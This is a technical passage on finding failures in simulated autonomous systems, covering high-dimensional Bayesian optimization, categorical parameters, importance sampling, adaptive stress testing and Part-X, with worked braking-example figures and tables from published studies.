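TaxiNet's tests varied six parameters, but a street scene can have several times as many. Tu and colleagues' scenarios average about eight road users. If each has two coordinates, a speed and a starting time, that makes 32 parameters before any for weather. Other parameters are categories, such as cloud type or car model. Even the sample configuration in VerifAI's documentation, in which a car must avoid traffic cones, has ten continuous parameters and three discrete ones with five possible values each.

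### What grows with the number of parameters

The table assumes five buckets per parameter and a Gaussian process whose length scale is half of each parameter's range:

| | 2 parameters | 6 parameters | 40 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a grid with ten values per parameter | 100 | 1 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Separate bucket probabilities | 10 | 30 | 200 |
| Combinations of buckets | 25 | 15,625 | 9 × 10²⁷ |
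| Correlation between the scores of two typical random points | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.000002 |
| Mean random draws to the first failure, if 1% of the space fails | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Grid search is the first method to become impractical as the number of parameters grows. At one minute per simulation, a grid with ten values for each of six parameters takes almost two years. Halton sampling needs no grid, but it covers pairs of parameters poorly when their bases are large, unless the engineer scrambles the digits.

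The last row stays the same because a random search depends only on the share of the space that fails. Ramezani and colleagues provide a striking example in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*. Their simplest method alternates between corner points and uniform random draws. On one Chasing Cars requirement with 40 parameters, it succeeded in all 20 searches, after about one simulation on average. On an F-16 problem with three parameters, it succeeded in one of 20 searches of up to 1,000 simulations. All eight corners were safe there, and nearly 20,000 random draws produced a single crash. (The angle ranges they give differ from those in the later competition, so the failures there may lie elsewhere.)

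Cross-entropy sampling with separate buckets has only 200 probabilities to learn for 40 parameters, but it misses interactions, as with the two cars at the crossing. It also picks up accidental patterns. Suppose the elite contains ten runs and 38 of the 40 parameters have no effect on the current failure. Each of their 190 buckets has an 11% chance of not appearing in the elite, so about 20 of them lose most of their probability in the first round by chance. This doesn't slow the search for the current failure, but it can hide another failure that depends on one of those parameters.

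With many parameters, simulated annealing has trouble finding a useful direction. The share of a typical random step's length that lies along the direction in which the score changes fastest falls from about 71% with two parameters to about 16% with 40, and half of those steps go the wrong way.

### Trust regions for Bayesian optimization

In a Gaussian process, one run's score helps predict another's only if their parameter values are close together. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, point out that the typical distance between random points grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With 24 parameters and a length scale of half the range, 5,000 runs were too few to distinguish the model from one that treats all scores as unrelated. With 18 parameters, the difference was visible after about 3,000 runs.

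One remedy is to search a smaller region. Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, introduced trust region Bayesian optimization (TuRBO). The settings below come from *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023):

1. Simulate an opening sample and place a box around the best point. Its sides initially cover about 80% of each parameter's range, with longer sides for parameters that have longer length scales.
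2. Fit a Gaussian process for this region, draw one random function from it, and simulate the point in the box where that function is lowest. This rule is called Thompson sampling.
3. Double the sides after three improvements in a row, and halve them after a set number of failures to improve.
4. When the sides fall below 1/128 of the range, discard the box and its model, then start again with a new one.

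With 40 parameters, a box that covers 80% of every range fills only 0.013% of the space. TuRBO therefore searches locally from the start, much as SOAR does, but fits a Gaussian process inside its box instead of a linear or quadratic formula. It can also search several boxes at once, in which case it draws a function from each box's Gaussian process and simulates the point with the lowest value across all the drawn functions. Promising boxes therefore get more runs, as in a bandit method.

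Local models can also work better when the score behaves differently in different places. On a robot problem with 14 parameters, Eriksson and colleagues fitted 20 local models to 200 points each and one global model to all 4,000. The local models predicted new scores better in every trial. However, TuRBO throws away what it has learned when it restarts. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) criticizes this as a waste of data.

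TuRBO's original tests mostly used between 1,500 and 20,000 evaluations, more than many falsification budgets allow. Ramezani and colleagues tested it on falsification problems with at most 1,000 simulations per search. They used a single box and tried several acquisition functions, of which the lower confidence bound did best on the hard problems. They also included line search, which draws random lines through the parameter space and minimizes the score along them. The table gives the number of successes in 20 searches and the mean number of simulations in successful ones:

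| Requirement | Parameters | Corners and random | Standard Bayesian | TuRBO | Line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, requirement 2 | 40 | 20; 3 | 20; 13 | 20; 87 | 20; 187 |
| Chasing Cars, requirement 2 | 40 | 20; 1 | 20; 6 | 18; 104 | 18; 304 |
| Transmission, requirement 7 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20; 242 | 20; 121 |
| Transmission, requirement 9 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20; 225 | 20; 75 |
| Chasing Cars, requirement 4 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 19; 717 | 2; 620 |
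| Magnet, fixed input format | 3 | 0 | 7; 230 | 3; 570 | 9; 400 |
| F-16 | 3 | 1; 767 | 5; 685 | 14; 303 | 13; 530 |

TuRBO helps on the three harder problems with 40 parameters, where standard Bayesian optimization never succeeded. But line search was faster on two of them, so a surrogate model isn't always necessary.

Where the failures lie matters as much as the number of parameters. Standard Bayesian optimization did well with 40 parameters when failures were at the ends of the parameter ranges, because it often sampled there. On the 13 requirements that corners and random draws always violated, it succeeded in 97% of searches, compared with 79% for TuRBO. On the 11 harder requirements, it succeeded in only 16%, compared with 80% for TuRBO. An engineer could therefore try some corners first and switch to TuRBO if none of them causes a failure.

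### Longer length scales instead of smaller regions

The opposite remedy is to keep searching the whole space but make the length scales longer. Hvarfner and colleagues make their prior for the length scales grow with the square root of the number of parameters. If a length scale of half the range suits two parameters, it becomes 1.73 times the range for 24 parameters, and the correlation between two typical points returns to 0.51. With this change, standard Bayesian optimization beat TuRBO and other specialized methods on several realistic problems, some with thousands of parameters.

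Fitting the length scales to the data doesn't reliably produce the same result. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) finds that if the fit starts from short length scales, the gradient of the likelihood can vanish, and the optimizer then leaves the length scales unchanged.

More recent results also favor simple models. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to about 6,000 parameters using a linear model of the score. An uncorrected linear model always chooses a point with at least one parameter at the end of its range, so the paper maps the space onto a sphere, which has no edges. In falsification, the uncorrected model might do well on benchmarks where the failures are at the corners of the space, but it would miss a failure at moderate settings.

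*BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) tested Hvarfner and colleagues' method on six problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters and found that adding trust regions brought no benefit. This weakens the case for TuRBO. The standard method in Ramezani and colleagues' paper was also probably weaker than the current one, because the paper's first version appeared in 2022, before the change to the length scales. But *BO-Arena* doesn't overturn the falsification results. None of its six problems is a falsification problem, and on three artificial functions a different method did best each time. Using a longer length scale also means assuming that the score changes more gradually, which is risky if a neural network can suddenly miss an obstacle. It would be useful to run both methods, with current settings, on the same driving scenario.

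### Searching fewer parameters at a time

Random embeddings reduce the number of variables to search without identifying which parameters matter. The search varies a few new variables, and a random linear formula converts them into values for all the original parameters. This works if the score depends mainly on a few directions in the parameter space and the formula happens to capture them.

REMBO, the best-known version, moves any value outside its range to the nearest end, so it tests the edges too often. Deshmukh and colleagues used it for falsification in 2017 and got results comparable to those of CMA-ES. According to Ramezani and colleagues, the 2017 study used a different embedding for each example and gave no clear advice on how to choose one.

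HeSBO avoids values outside the ranges by assigning each original parameter to one of the new variables, with a random sign. Suppose the braking example has 38 extra parameters that have no effect, and HeSBO uses eight variables. Speed and distance share a variable with probability 1/8. If they do, half of the time their signs tie high speeds to long distances, and the search can't reach a crash. About 6% of embeddings fail however long the search runs, so an engineer should try several.

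An additive kernel keeps all the parameters but assumes that the score is a sum of functions that each depend on only one or two of them. To estimate each function, the model needs earlier tests that are close in those one or two parameters, not in all 40. The original braking score, d − 0.5v − v²/16, is the sum of a function of distance and a function of speed. If the network reacts a second later at dusk, the score drops by a further v at dusk, so the model needs a function of speed and time of day together. There are 780 possible pairs among 40 parameters, and Eriksson and colleagues note that methods for learning which parameters to group train many Gaussian processes and don't scale to large numbers of evaluations.

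Screening is meant to remove parameters that have no effect before the search starts, as Fremont and colleagues did with the tire mark. The simplest version changes one parameter at a time from a base setting, which takes 41 simulations for 40 parameters. It can miss interactions between parameters. For example, the color of the disabled car seems irrelevant if the base setting has no traffic cones, but an orange car can hide cones when they are present. Repeating the test from ten base settings takes 410 simulations, more than a quarter of a budget of 1,500 simulations. Screening can help a Gaussian process, but it doesn't speed up random sampling.

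Dreossi and colleagues searched perception separately in their emergency braking work. This approach is more promising when many of the parameters affect only the image. If rendering and classifying an image takes 10 ms, the search can test 6,000 images in the time of a one-minute simulation. The search still has to confirm these failures in the full simulation, because a mistake in one image may be harmless.

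### Cloud types in a Gaussian process

Elimelech and colleagues say that most falsification methods assume continuous ranges and don't naturally support discrete parameters. Genetic algorithms are an exception, because they can change a setting by swapping one category for another.

Suppose we add six cloud types to the braking example with distances from 60 to 100 m: broken, cirrus, clear, overcast, scattered and stratus. Suppose also that the network detects the obstacle one second later under stratus than under the others. The car always stops in time under the other five types, but under stratus it crashes at 3.8% of the combinations of speed and distance, all above 21 m/s. This is 0.64% of the whole space, so a random search needs 156 simulations on average to find a crash.

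Numbering the cloud types alphabetically from 1 to 6 gives them an order unrelated to the weather. With a length scale of 2, a Gaussian process would assign a correlation of 0.88 between clear (3) and overcast (4), but only 0.04 between broken (1) and stratus (6).

Rounding can also make the search repeat simulations. For example, the search may choose cloud type 3.4, which the simulator rounds to 3. If the program stores the result at 3, the model's uncertainty at 3.4 remains, and the search may choose 3.4 again. Rounding before the kernel computes distances prevents these repeats, but the kernel still treats the cloud types as if they were ordered.

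A one-hot code uses six variables, one per type, and sets one of them to 1 and the others to 0. All types are then equally far apart, but the search has eight variables instead of three. If the search treats the six as continuous, it can propose a setting such as 40% clear and 30% stratus, which the program must convert into a single type.

A category kernel avoids these artificial settings. It multiplies the ordinary kernel for speed and distance by 1 if two runs have the same cloud type and by a number r between 0 and 1 if they don't. Results under clear skies then count as partial evidence about results under stratus.

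If r is too high, the model can miss failures. At 24 m/s and 65 m, the score is 17 under the five harmless types and −7 under stratus. Suppose the search has simulated this setting under all five harmless types, and the model has m = 50 and σ = 20. The model then gives stratus a 7% chance of a crash if r = 0.5, but only 0.5% if r = 0.9. Because the five results agree, fitting r to them pushes it upward, so the model is likely to underestimate the chance of a crash under the one type that differs. A few runs under every type, chosen without the model, protect against this.

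Sometimes an engineer can replace a category with measurable properties. VerifAI's sample configuration describes the disabled car's color with three continuous numbers instead of a list of names. An engineer could likewise replace the car model with a length, a width and a height, if the simulator can create cars with specified dimensions.

### Category probabilities, bandits and trees

Cross-entropy sampling handles categories easily, because it can give each category its own probability and doesn't need a measure of distance between them. In the cloud example, stratus runs would make up about 35% of the lowest-scoring fifth of a large first batch, compared with 17% of the whole batch. With a smoothing factor of 0.7, the update would then raise the probability of sampling stratus from 17% to 29%, possibly before any run has crashed. VerifAI's version, however, starts to adapt only after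 the first violation.

Scenic passes a choice from a list to VerifAI as a whole number giving the option's position. This is harmless for cross-entropy, which gives every position a separate probability. A sampler that measures distances between points would have to treat the positions as unordered categories, because their order has no meaning.

Another approach is to run a separate continuous search in each category and use a bandit to move runs toward categories with low scores. Dividing the runs equally among six random searches gains nothing, because the search under stratus needs 26 runs on average and gets only every sixth run, so the mean wait is again 156 runs. If the bandit gives stratus half of the runs after an opening sample, the mean wait from then on falls to 52 runs, and a score-guided search inside the category could reduce it further. However, the number of arms multiplies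 when there are several categorical parameters. The three cone parameters in VerifAI's example have 125 combinations, and five opening runs for each would take 625 simulations.

Tree-based surrogates divide the runs by yes-or-no questions, such as "is the cloud type stratus?" and then "is the speed above 21 m/s?". They don't need a distance between categories, and different branches can use different parameters. FlexiFal, one of the ARCH-COMP tools, uses a tree-based surrogate. An ordinary regression tree predicts the average score of the runs in a branch, so it can't predict a violation until one of the runs contains one, but it can still identify the branch with the runs that came closest to a violation.

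The number of parameters can vary. If a scene has between one and ten cars, a fixed-length parameter list needs entries for ten, even though the entries for absent cars have no effect. A Gaussian process may then treat two identical scenes as different. Elimelech and colleagues propose searching over whole environments instead, changing one object at a time and recomputing only the affected part of the simulation. They report better results than other methods when testing a car that uses a neural network to steer around obstacles.

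### Covering pairs and triples of values

Combinatorial testing guarantees t-way coverage, which means that every combination of values of any t parameters appears in at least one test. The ranges of continuous parameters must first be divided into buckets.

With six cloud types, five speed buckets and five distance buckets, 30 runs are enough to cover all pairs of values. If the types are numbered from 0 to 5 and the buckets from 0 to 4, one way is to run every type with every speed and set the distance bucket to the remainder when the sum of the type and speed numbers is divided by 5. For example, type 4 at speed 3 gets distance 2.

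The crashes in this example depend on all three parameters, so covering every pair of values helps little. Only one of the 30 runs combines stratus with the top speed, and its distance may be too long for a crash. If the numbering of the types and buckets and the values within each bucket are all random, the chance of a crash among the 30 runs is 19%, compared with 18% for 30 uniform random draws. Covering all 150 triples raises the chance to 78%, compared with 62% for 150 random draws.

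Pairwise coverage is more useful when there are many categories and two values alone cause the failure, such as an orange car together with traffic cones. Forty parameters with five values each give 19,500 pairs of values, and 242 random runs miss about one pair on average. A greedy algorithm, which keeps adding the run that covers the most new pairs, usually needs far fewer runs. Triples are harder to cover, because random sampling needs about 1,750 runs to miss only about one triple on average, which exceeds a budget of 1,500.

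### Invalid scenes and the score of a rejected point

Some combinations of parameters make no sense, such as two cars in the same place. Scenic lets an outside sampler, by default VerifAI's Halton sampler, set the parameters that the user marks as external. As Scenic's *Scene Generation* explains, the sampler chooses its values first, and Scenic then draws the remaining random values. If the scene breaks one of the program's rules, Scenic rejects it and tries again.

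Rejected scenes are not simulated, but they still affect the sampler. Halton points cover the proposed settings evenly, but the settings that pass may be covered unevenly. A rejection may also result from Scenic's own random draws, so the same external values could pass on the next attempt. Even among valid scenes, those draws can change the score, so a surrogate model should treat the results as noisy.

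An active sampler also needs a score for its last point. After a rejection, Scenic gives the sampler a default score of 1, which keeps cross-entropy from updating. According to a comment in the Scenic source code, users of other active samplers should set a suitable value.

A score of 1 means different things under different requirements. In the braking example, it means the car stopped 1 m short of the obstacle, so an invalid scene looks like a near miss. A standard annealing search at a score of 20 would always accept a move to an invalid scene. At a temperature of 1, it would accept a move back to 20 with a probability of only about 6 in a billion, so it could stay among the invalid scenes. In TaxiNet's requirement, the score can't exceed 1.5, and 1 means the aircraft stayed within half a meter of the centerline. Invalid scenes would then look very safe, which would steer the search away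 from nearby settings.

Giving rejected points a very high score can steer the search away from the scenes it should test. Suppose Scenic rejects scenes in which two cars start less than 5 m apart, and the most dangerous valid scenes have a gap just above 5 m. If a rejected point scores 100, a Gaussian process with a mean of 20 predicts about 91 half a length scale away, so the search avoids those dangerous scenes.

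It is safer to keep rejected points out of the model of the score. A second model can estimate the probability that a scene is valid, and the search can multiply the expected improvement by this probability. Often the engineer can avoid rejections altogether by choosing different parameters. For example, if the sampler picks the first car's position and a gap of at least 5 m, instead of two positions, no scene can break the gap rule.

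## One failure, varied failures or a failure probability: what the search is for

Studies often rank samplers differently because they measure success against different aims. A search that finds a crash on its fifth run and then repeats it a thousand times does very well if engineers want one counterexample, but badly if they want to know what else can go wrong. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the likeliest failure and estimating the probability of failure. Engineers who want to repair or retrain a system have a fourth task, finding many kinds of failure.

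| Aim | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| One counterexample | Falsification rate, and simulations needed to find the first failure |
| Varied counterexamples | Number of distinct kinds, or share of the failure region that the search reaches |
| Likeliest failure | Likelihood of the failing run under a model of real conditions |
| Failure probability | An estimate with a confidence interval |

### Counting kinds of failure

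The number of failures found is a poor measure of their variety. *Dynasto* groups similar failures together, and about 200 distinct failures per driving system formed about 12 clusters. Its genetic algorithm found more failures than random sampling of the initial conditions but only slightly more clusters, and the difference in clusters was not statistically significant.

Cluster counts depend on how similar two runs must be to share a cluster, so they are comparable only between searches that use the same similarity threshold. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists alternatives, including the number of failure types and the variation in collision angles, relative speeds and points of impact.

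Coverage of the failure region is a more direct measure, but it requires knowing where the region is. In the braking example, a bandit sampler that keeps pairing the top speed bucket with the nearest distance bucket can reach only 73% of the region, however many crashes it finds. (In CARLA, the bandit sampler still spread its runs more widely than cross-entropy did.)

A search can also aim for variety directly. In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) move a set of starting conditions through the parameter space together. Each one is attracted to high-risk areas and repelled by the others, so they don't all end up at the same failure. In CARLA, with Apollo, Autoware and a driving system trained end to end, the method raised the rate of safety violations by up to 27.68% over the baselines, scenario diversity by up to 9.6% and map coverage by up to 16.78%.

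### The likeliest failure

The scenario with the lowest score can be far from the most likely failure. Suppose speeds in real traffic follow a normal distribution with mean 15 m/s and standard deviation 3 m/s, and all distances in the braking example are equally likely. The lowest score, −21.6, is at 25 m/s and 30 m. The most likely crashes happen at about 18.3 m/s and 30 m, where the probability density is about 140 times as high but the car barely hits the obstacle.

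Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the likeliest failure because some failure is almost always possible. An oncoming car can swerve into our lane at the last moment, for instance, and no driver could avoid it. Their method builds a run step by step, choosing disturbances such as a pilot's maneuvers, and gives these rewards:

- at each step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density
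- at the end of a run that fails, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run that doesn't fail, a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed

Adding log densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so the failing run with the highest total is the most likely failure. A form of Monte Carlo tree search chooses the disturbances by controlling only the simulator's random seeds, so it works even when the simulator's internal state is inaccessible.

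They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. A failure meant violating the 500-foot and 100-foot separation requirement described earlier. Searches from 100 realistic starting situations with two aircraft found 18 failures. Plain random simulation with the same computing time found none, which is strong evidence for guiding the search when failures are this rare.

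With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found a failure. In several of those failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same climb rate, so they came closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem.

The most likely single failure is not necessarily of the most common kind. If one failure scenario has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a thousand scenarios of another kind have a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, the first is the most likely single scenario, but the others together are 100 times as likely. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that the original adaptive stress testing method tends to repeat the same types of failure and to find unavoidable ones. They added knowledge about driving to the reward, and the search then found a wider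 range of failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the method found more failures than the baselines, and more likely ones.

### Why the share of failures needs weights

Suppose an engineer wants to know how often the car in the braking example crashes. After one cross-entropy update, 12.7% of the sampler's runs end in a crash, but only 5.0% of the parameter space leads to one. The 12.7% depends on where the sampler concentrates its runs, and it would rise with every further update even though the car stays the same.

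Importance weighting corrects for this. Let q be the distribution the engineer cares about, here the uniform one, and f the distribution the sampler draws from. Each failing run counts as q(x)/f(x) failures instead of one:

estimated p = (1/n) × the sum of q(x)/f(x) over the failing runs

In the example, every pair of buckets has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 under q. The updated sampler picks the top speed bucket with probability 0.235 and the nearest distance bucket with probability 0.41, so the pair has probability 0.096 and a crash there has a weight of 0.04/0.096, or 0.42. These are the expected results of 1,000 runs:

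| Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Crashes | Weight | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–25 | 30–44 | 87 | 0.42 | 36.1 |
| 21–25 | 44–58 | 8 | 0.72 | 5.8 |
| 17–21 | 30–44 | 32 | 0.24 | 7.7 |
| Total | | 127 | | 49.6 |

Dividing 49.6 by 1,000 gives 5.0%, the correct value. The variance of this estimate is (M − p²)/n, where M is the average squared weight over all runs, counting safe runs as zero. Here M is 0.021, so 1,000 weighted runs are about as precise as 2,500 uniformly drawn ones.

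If the sampler keeps adapting, each run's weight must be calculated using the distribution that run was drawn from. Standard Bayesian optimization calculates its next point instead of drawing it from a distribution, so weights cannot convert the fraction of its runs that fail into an estimate of the failure probability.

### When the variance explodes

The variance becomes very large when the sampler almost never visits part of the failure region. In the crossing example, half of the collisions involve two fast cars, but a cross-entropy sampler that drops its weights can end up drawing two fast cars only about twice in a million runs. Under q, a quarter of all runs have two fast cars, so the weight of a fast collision is 0.25/0.000002, or 125,000.

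With a budget of 1,500 runs, the sampler will almost certainly draw no fast pair, and the estimate will be about half the true probability. A single fast collision would raise the estimate to 83, although a probability can't exceed 1. Corso and colleagues' survey recommends watching for large weights as a warning sign. That check fails here because the run with the huge weight usually doesn't appear in the sample, and the weights that do appear are all small.

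Reserving one run in ten for draws from q also helps, because the combined distribution is at least 0.1q everywhere and so no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs.

The choice of q matters as much as the weights. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests dividing test cases into classes and reweighting the results by how often each class occurs in operation. For example, if half the tests take place at dusk and half in daylight, and 10% of the dusk tests and 1% of the daylight tests fail, the raw failure rate is 5.5%. If dusk makes up only 5% of actual driving, the failure rate on the road would be about 1.5%.

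### Estimating very small probabilities

Cross-entropy sampling was originally developed to estimate very small probabilities, and with its weights it can still do so. Uniform sampling is impractical for probabilities this small. If one run in 100,000 fails, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes ten million uniformly sampled runs.

Multilevel splitting estimates a small failure probability as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of runs score below 20, a tenth of those score below 10, and so on through five levels, the failure probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Each factor takes far fewer runs to estimate than the failure probability itself, provided the method can generate new runs that stay below the current level.

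*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard levels with a gradual penalty. The method starts with samples from q and then multiplies the density of each safe point by exp(−βρ), where β grows from round to round. The samples move toward failures with the help of the gradient of the score. Bridge sampling compares samples from neighboring rounds to estimate the ratio by which the total probability mass has shrunk, and the product of these ratios is used to estimate the failure probability. The comparison works best when neighboring distributions overlap, so a neural network first transforms both into a similar shape.

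All methods had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations per problem. The table gives their typical relative errors over ten trials, calculated from the published mean-square errors:

| System | Failures per million runs | Plain random | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controller for a car on a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
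| Rocket landing, second design | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing car, first network | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, second network | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The racing cars are the closest to a camera-based driving system, because their networks plan from images. Their average rewards were almost equal, at 903 and 899, yet one fails more than twice as often as the other. The simulator gave no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues obtained them from a Gaussian process fitted to the scores. (For these two rows, the errors leave out any bias, because even two million random runs didn't give a precise true value.)

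On the hill problem, splitting did worse than random sampling because the failure region has an irregular shape. On an artificial problem, random sampling was more efficient than the adaptive methods when more than about one run in 1,000 failed. The number of runs is also a serious obstacle for driving simulation, since 50,000 runs at one minute each take about 35 days on one machine.

### Part-X: dividing the space into safe and unsafe regions

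Part-X estimates how much of the parameter space fails and where. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, designed it to provide a guarantee when a search ends without a failure. It starts with the whole space as one region and proceeds like this:

1. In each undecided region, simulate an opening sample and some points with high expected improvement, then fit a separate Gaussian process.
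2. Estimate the lowest and highest scores in the region, with a margin for uncertainty. If even the highest is below zero, label the region violating. If even the lowest is above zero, label it satisfying.
3. Cut every region that is still undecided in half along a random parameter.
4. Spend some runs on labeled regions, especially where the model gives failures a higher probability, and withdraw any label that no longer fits.
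5. Repeat until the budget runs out or the undecided regions are too small to cut.

Part-X estimates the volume of the failure region as the share of the space where the models predict a negative score. It can also apply steps 2 and 3 to another tool's runs to show which parts of the failure region that tool found.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested it on the F-16, varying the three starting angles (over ranges that differ from the later competition's). A higher starting altitude makes crashes rarer. Part-X made 50 searches of up to 5,000 simulations at each altitude:

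| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X: searches with a crash | Part-X: estimated crashes per million | Random: searches with a crash | Random: crashes per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 687 | 50 | 679 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 4.9 | 15 | 2.3 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 4.2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

The random results are consistent with each other only if each random search used about 250,000 simulations, 50 times Part-X's budget. In that case, Part-X was far more efficient at finding rare crashes. Its volume estimates are good at 2,300 feet but less reliable higher up. At 2,338.4 feet, 12.5 million random runs without a crash would mean fewer than about 0.24 crashes per million, so Part-X's estimate of 3.3 would be more than ten times too high.

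At altitudes of 2,338 feet and above, the lower bound of Part-X's confidence intervals is zero, even where it had found crashes. Pedrielli and colleagues call such an interval inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In ARCH-COMP, by contrast, Part-X gave an interval that was too narrow, from zero to zero.

Part-X's theoretical bound on mislabeled volume assumes that the score is smooth within subregions, that the initial model passes a check against held-out data, and that the Gaussian process's variance and length scales are known. In practice the program has to estimate the variance and length scales from the runs. The proof also uses a learning-theory result of a kind that normally requires independent draws, but Part-X chooses some of its points by expected improvement.

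*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) doesn't use a model of the score. Its method, DISE, also works region by region, but it uses a solver to prove what happens in some regions and samples only the others. DISE needs access to the program's code, so it doesn't suit a black-box driving simulator.

### When a search finds nothing

If 1,500 independent random runs produce no failure, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that less than 0.2% of the space fails. An active search that finds no failure in 1,500 runs gives no such limit.

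If the network in the braking example is slow only for an hour around sunset, a search guided by a Gaussian process may never test that hour. Up to 4% of the space could then fail, 20 times the limit for random runs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their aircraft searches. When a search found no near collision, they couldn't tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed one.

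Assuming a limit on how fast the score changes can rule out failures near a tested speed. In the original braking example, the score changes by at most 3.6 for each m/s of speed, so if a run scores 25, all speeds within 6.9 m/s of the tested speed are safe at the same distance. This argument fails if the network suddenly reacts later at dusk.

Reserving some runs for independent uniform draws gives an upper limit on the failing share of the space without such an assumption. If 150 of the 1,500 runs are uniform and none of them fails, less than about 2% of the space fails, whatever the other runs find. This limit is ten times as high as it would be if all 1,500 runs were uniform and none failed, but the engineer can use the other 1,350 runs to search for failures.

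After a search has found some failures, it remains to estimate the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind. The classic Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 1,000 independent runs produce 12 kinds of failure and two of them appear only once, the estimated chance is about 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound for this chance that tightens according to the variance observed so far, whereas the width of its Good–Turing baseline depends only on the number of runs and the confidence level. A failure too rare to appear in any feasible number of runs could still be catastrophic, and the paper notes that its bound ignores how much harm a failure does.

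Researchers still disagree about how many clean or nearly clean runs are enough. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists stopping rules, the remaining risk and the effect of simulator accuracy among the open questions for autonomous vehicles. In its models, neither testing by scenario nor testing by miles driven is better in all cases. Even showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 7,700 random tests if its true failure rate is half that, according to a formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. At one minute each, those tests would take more than five days.
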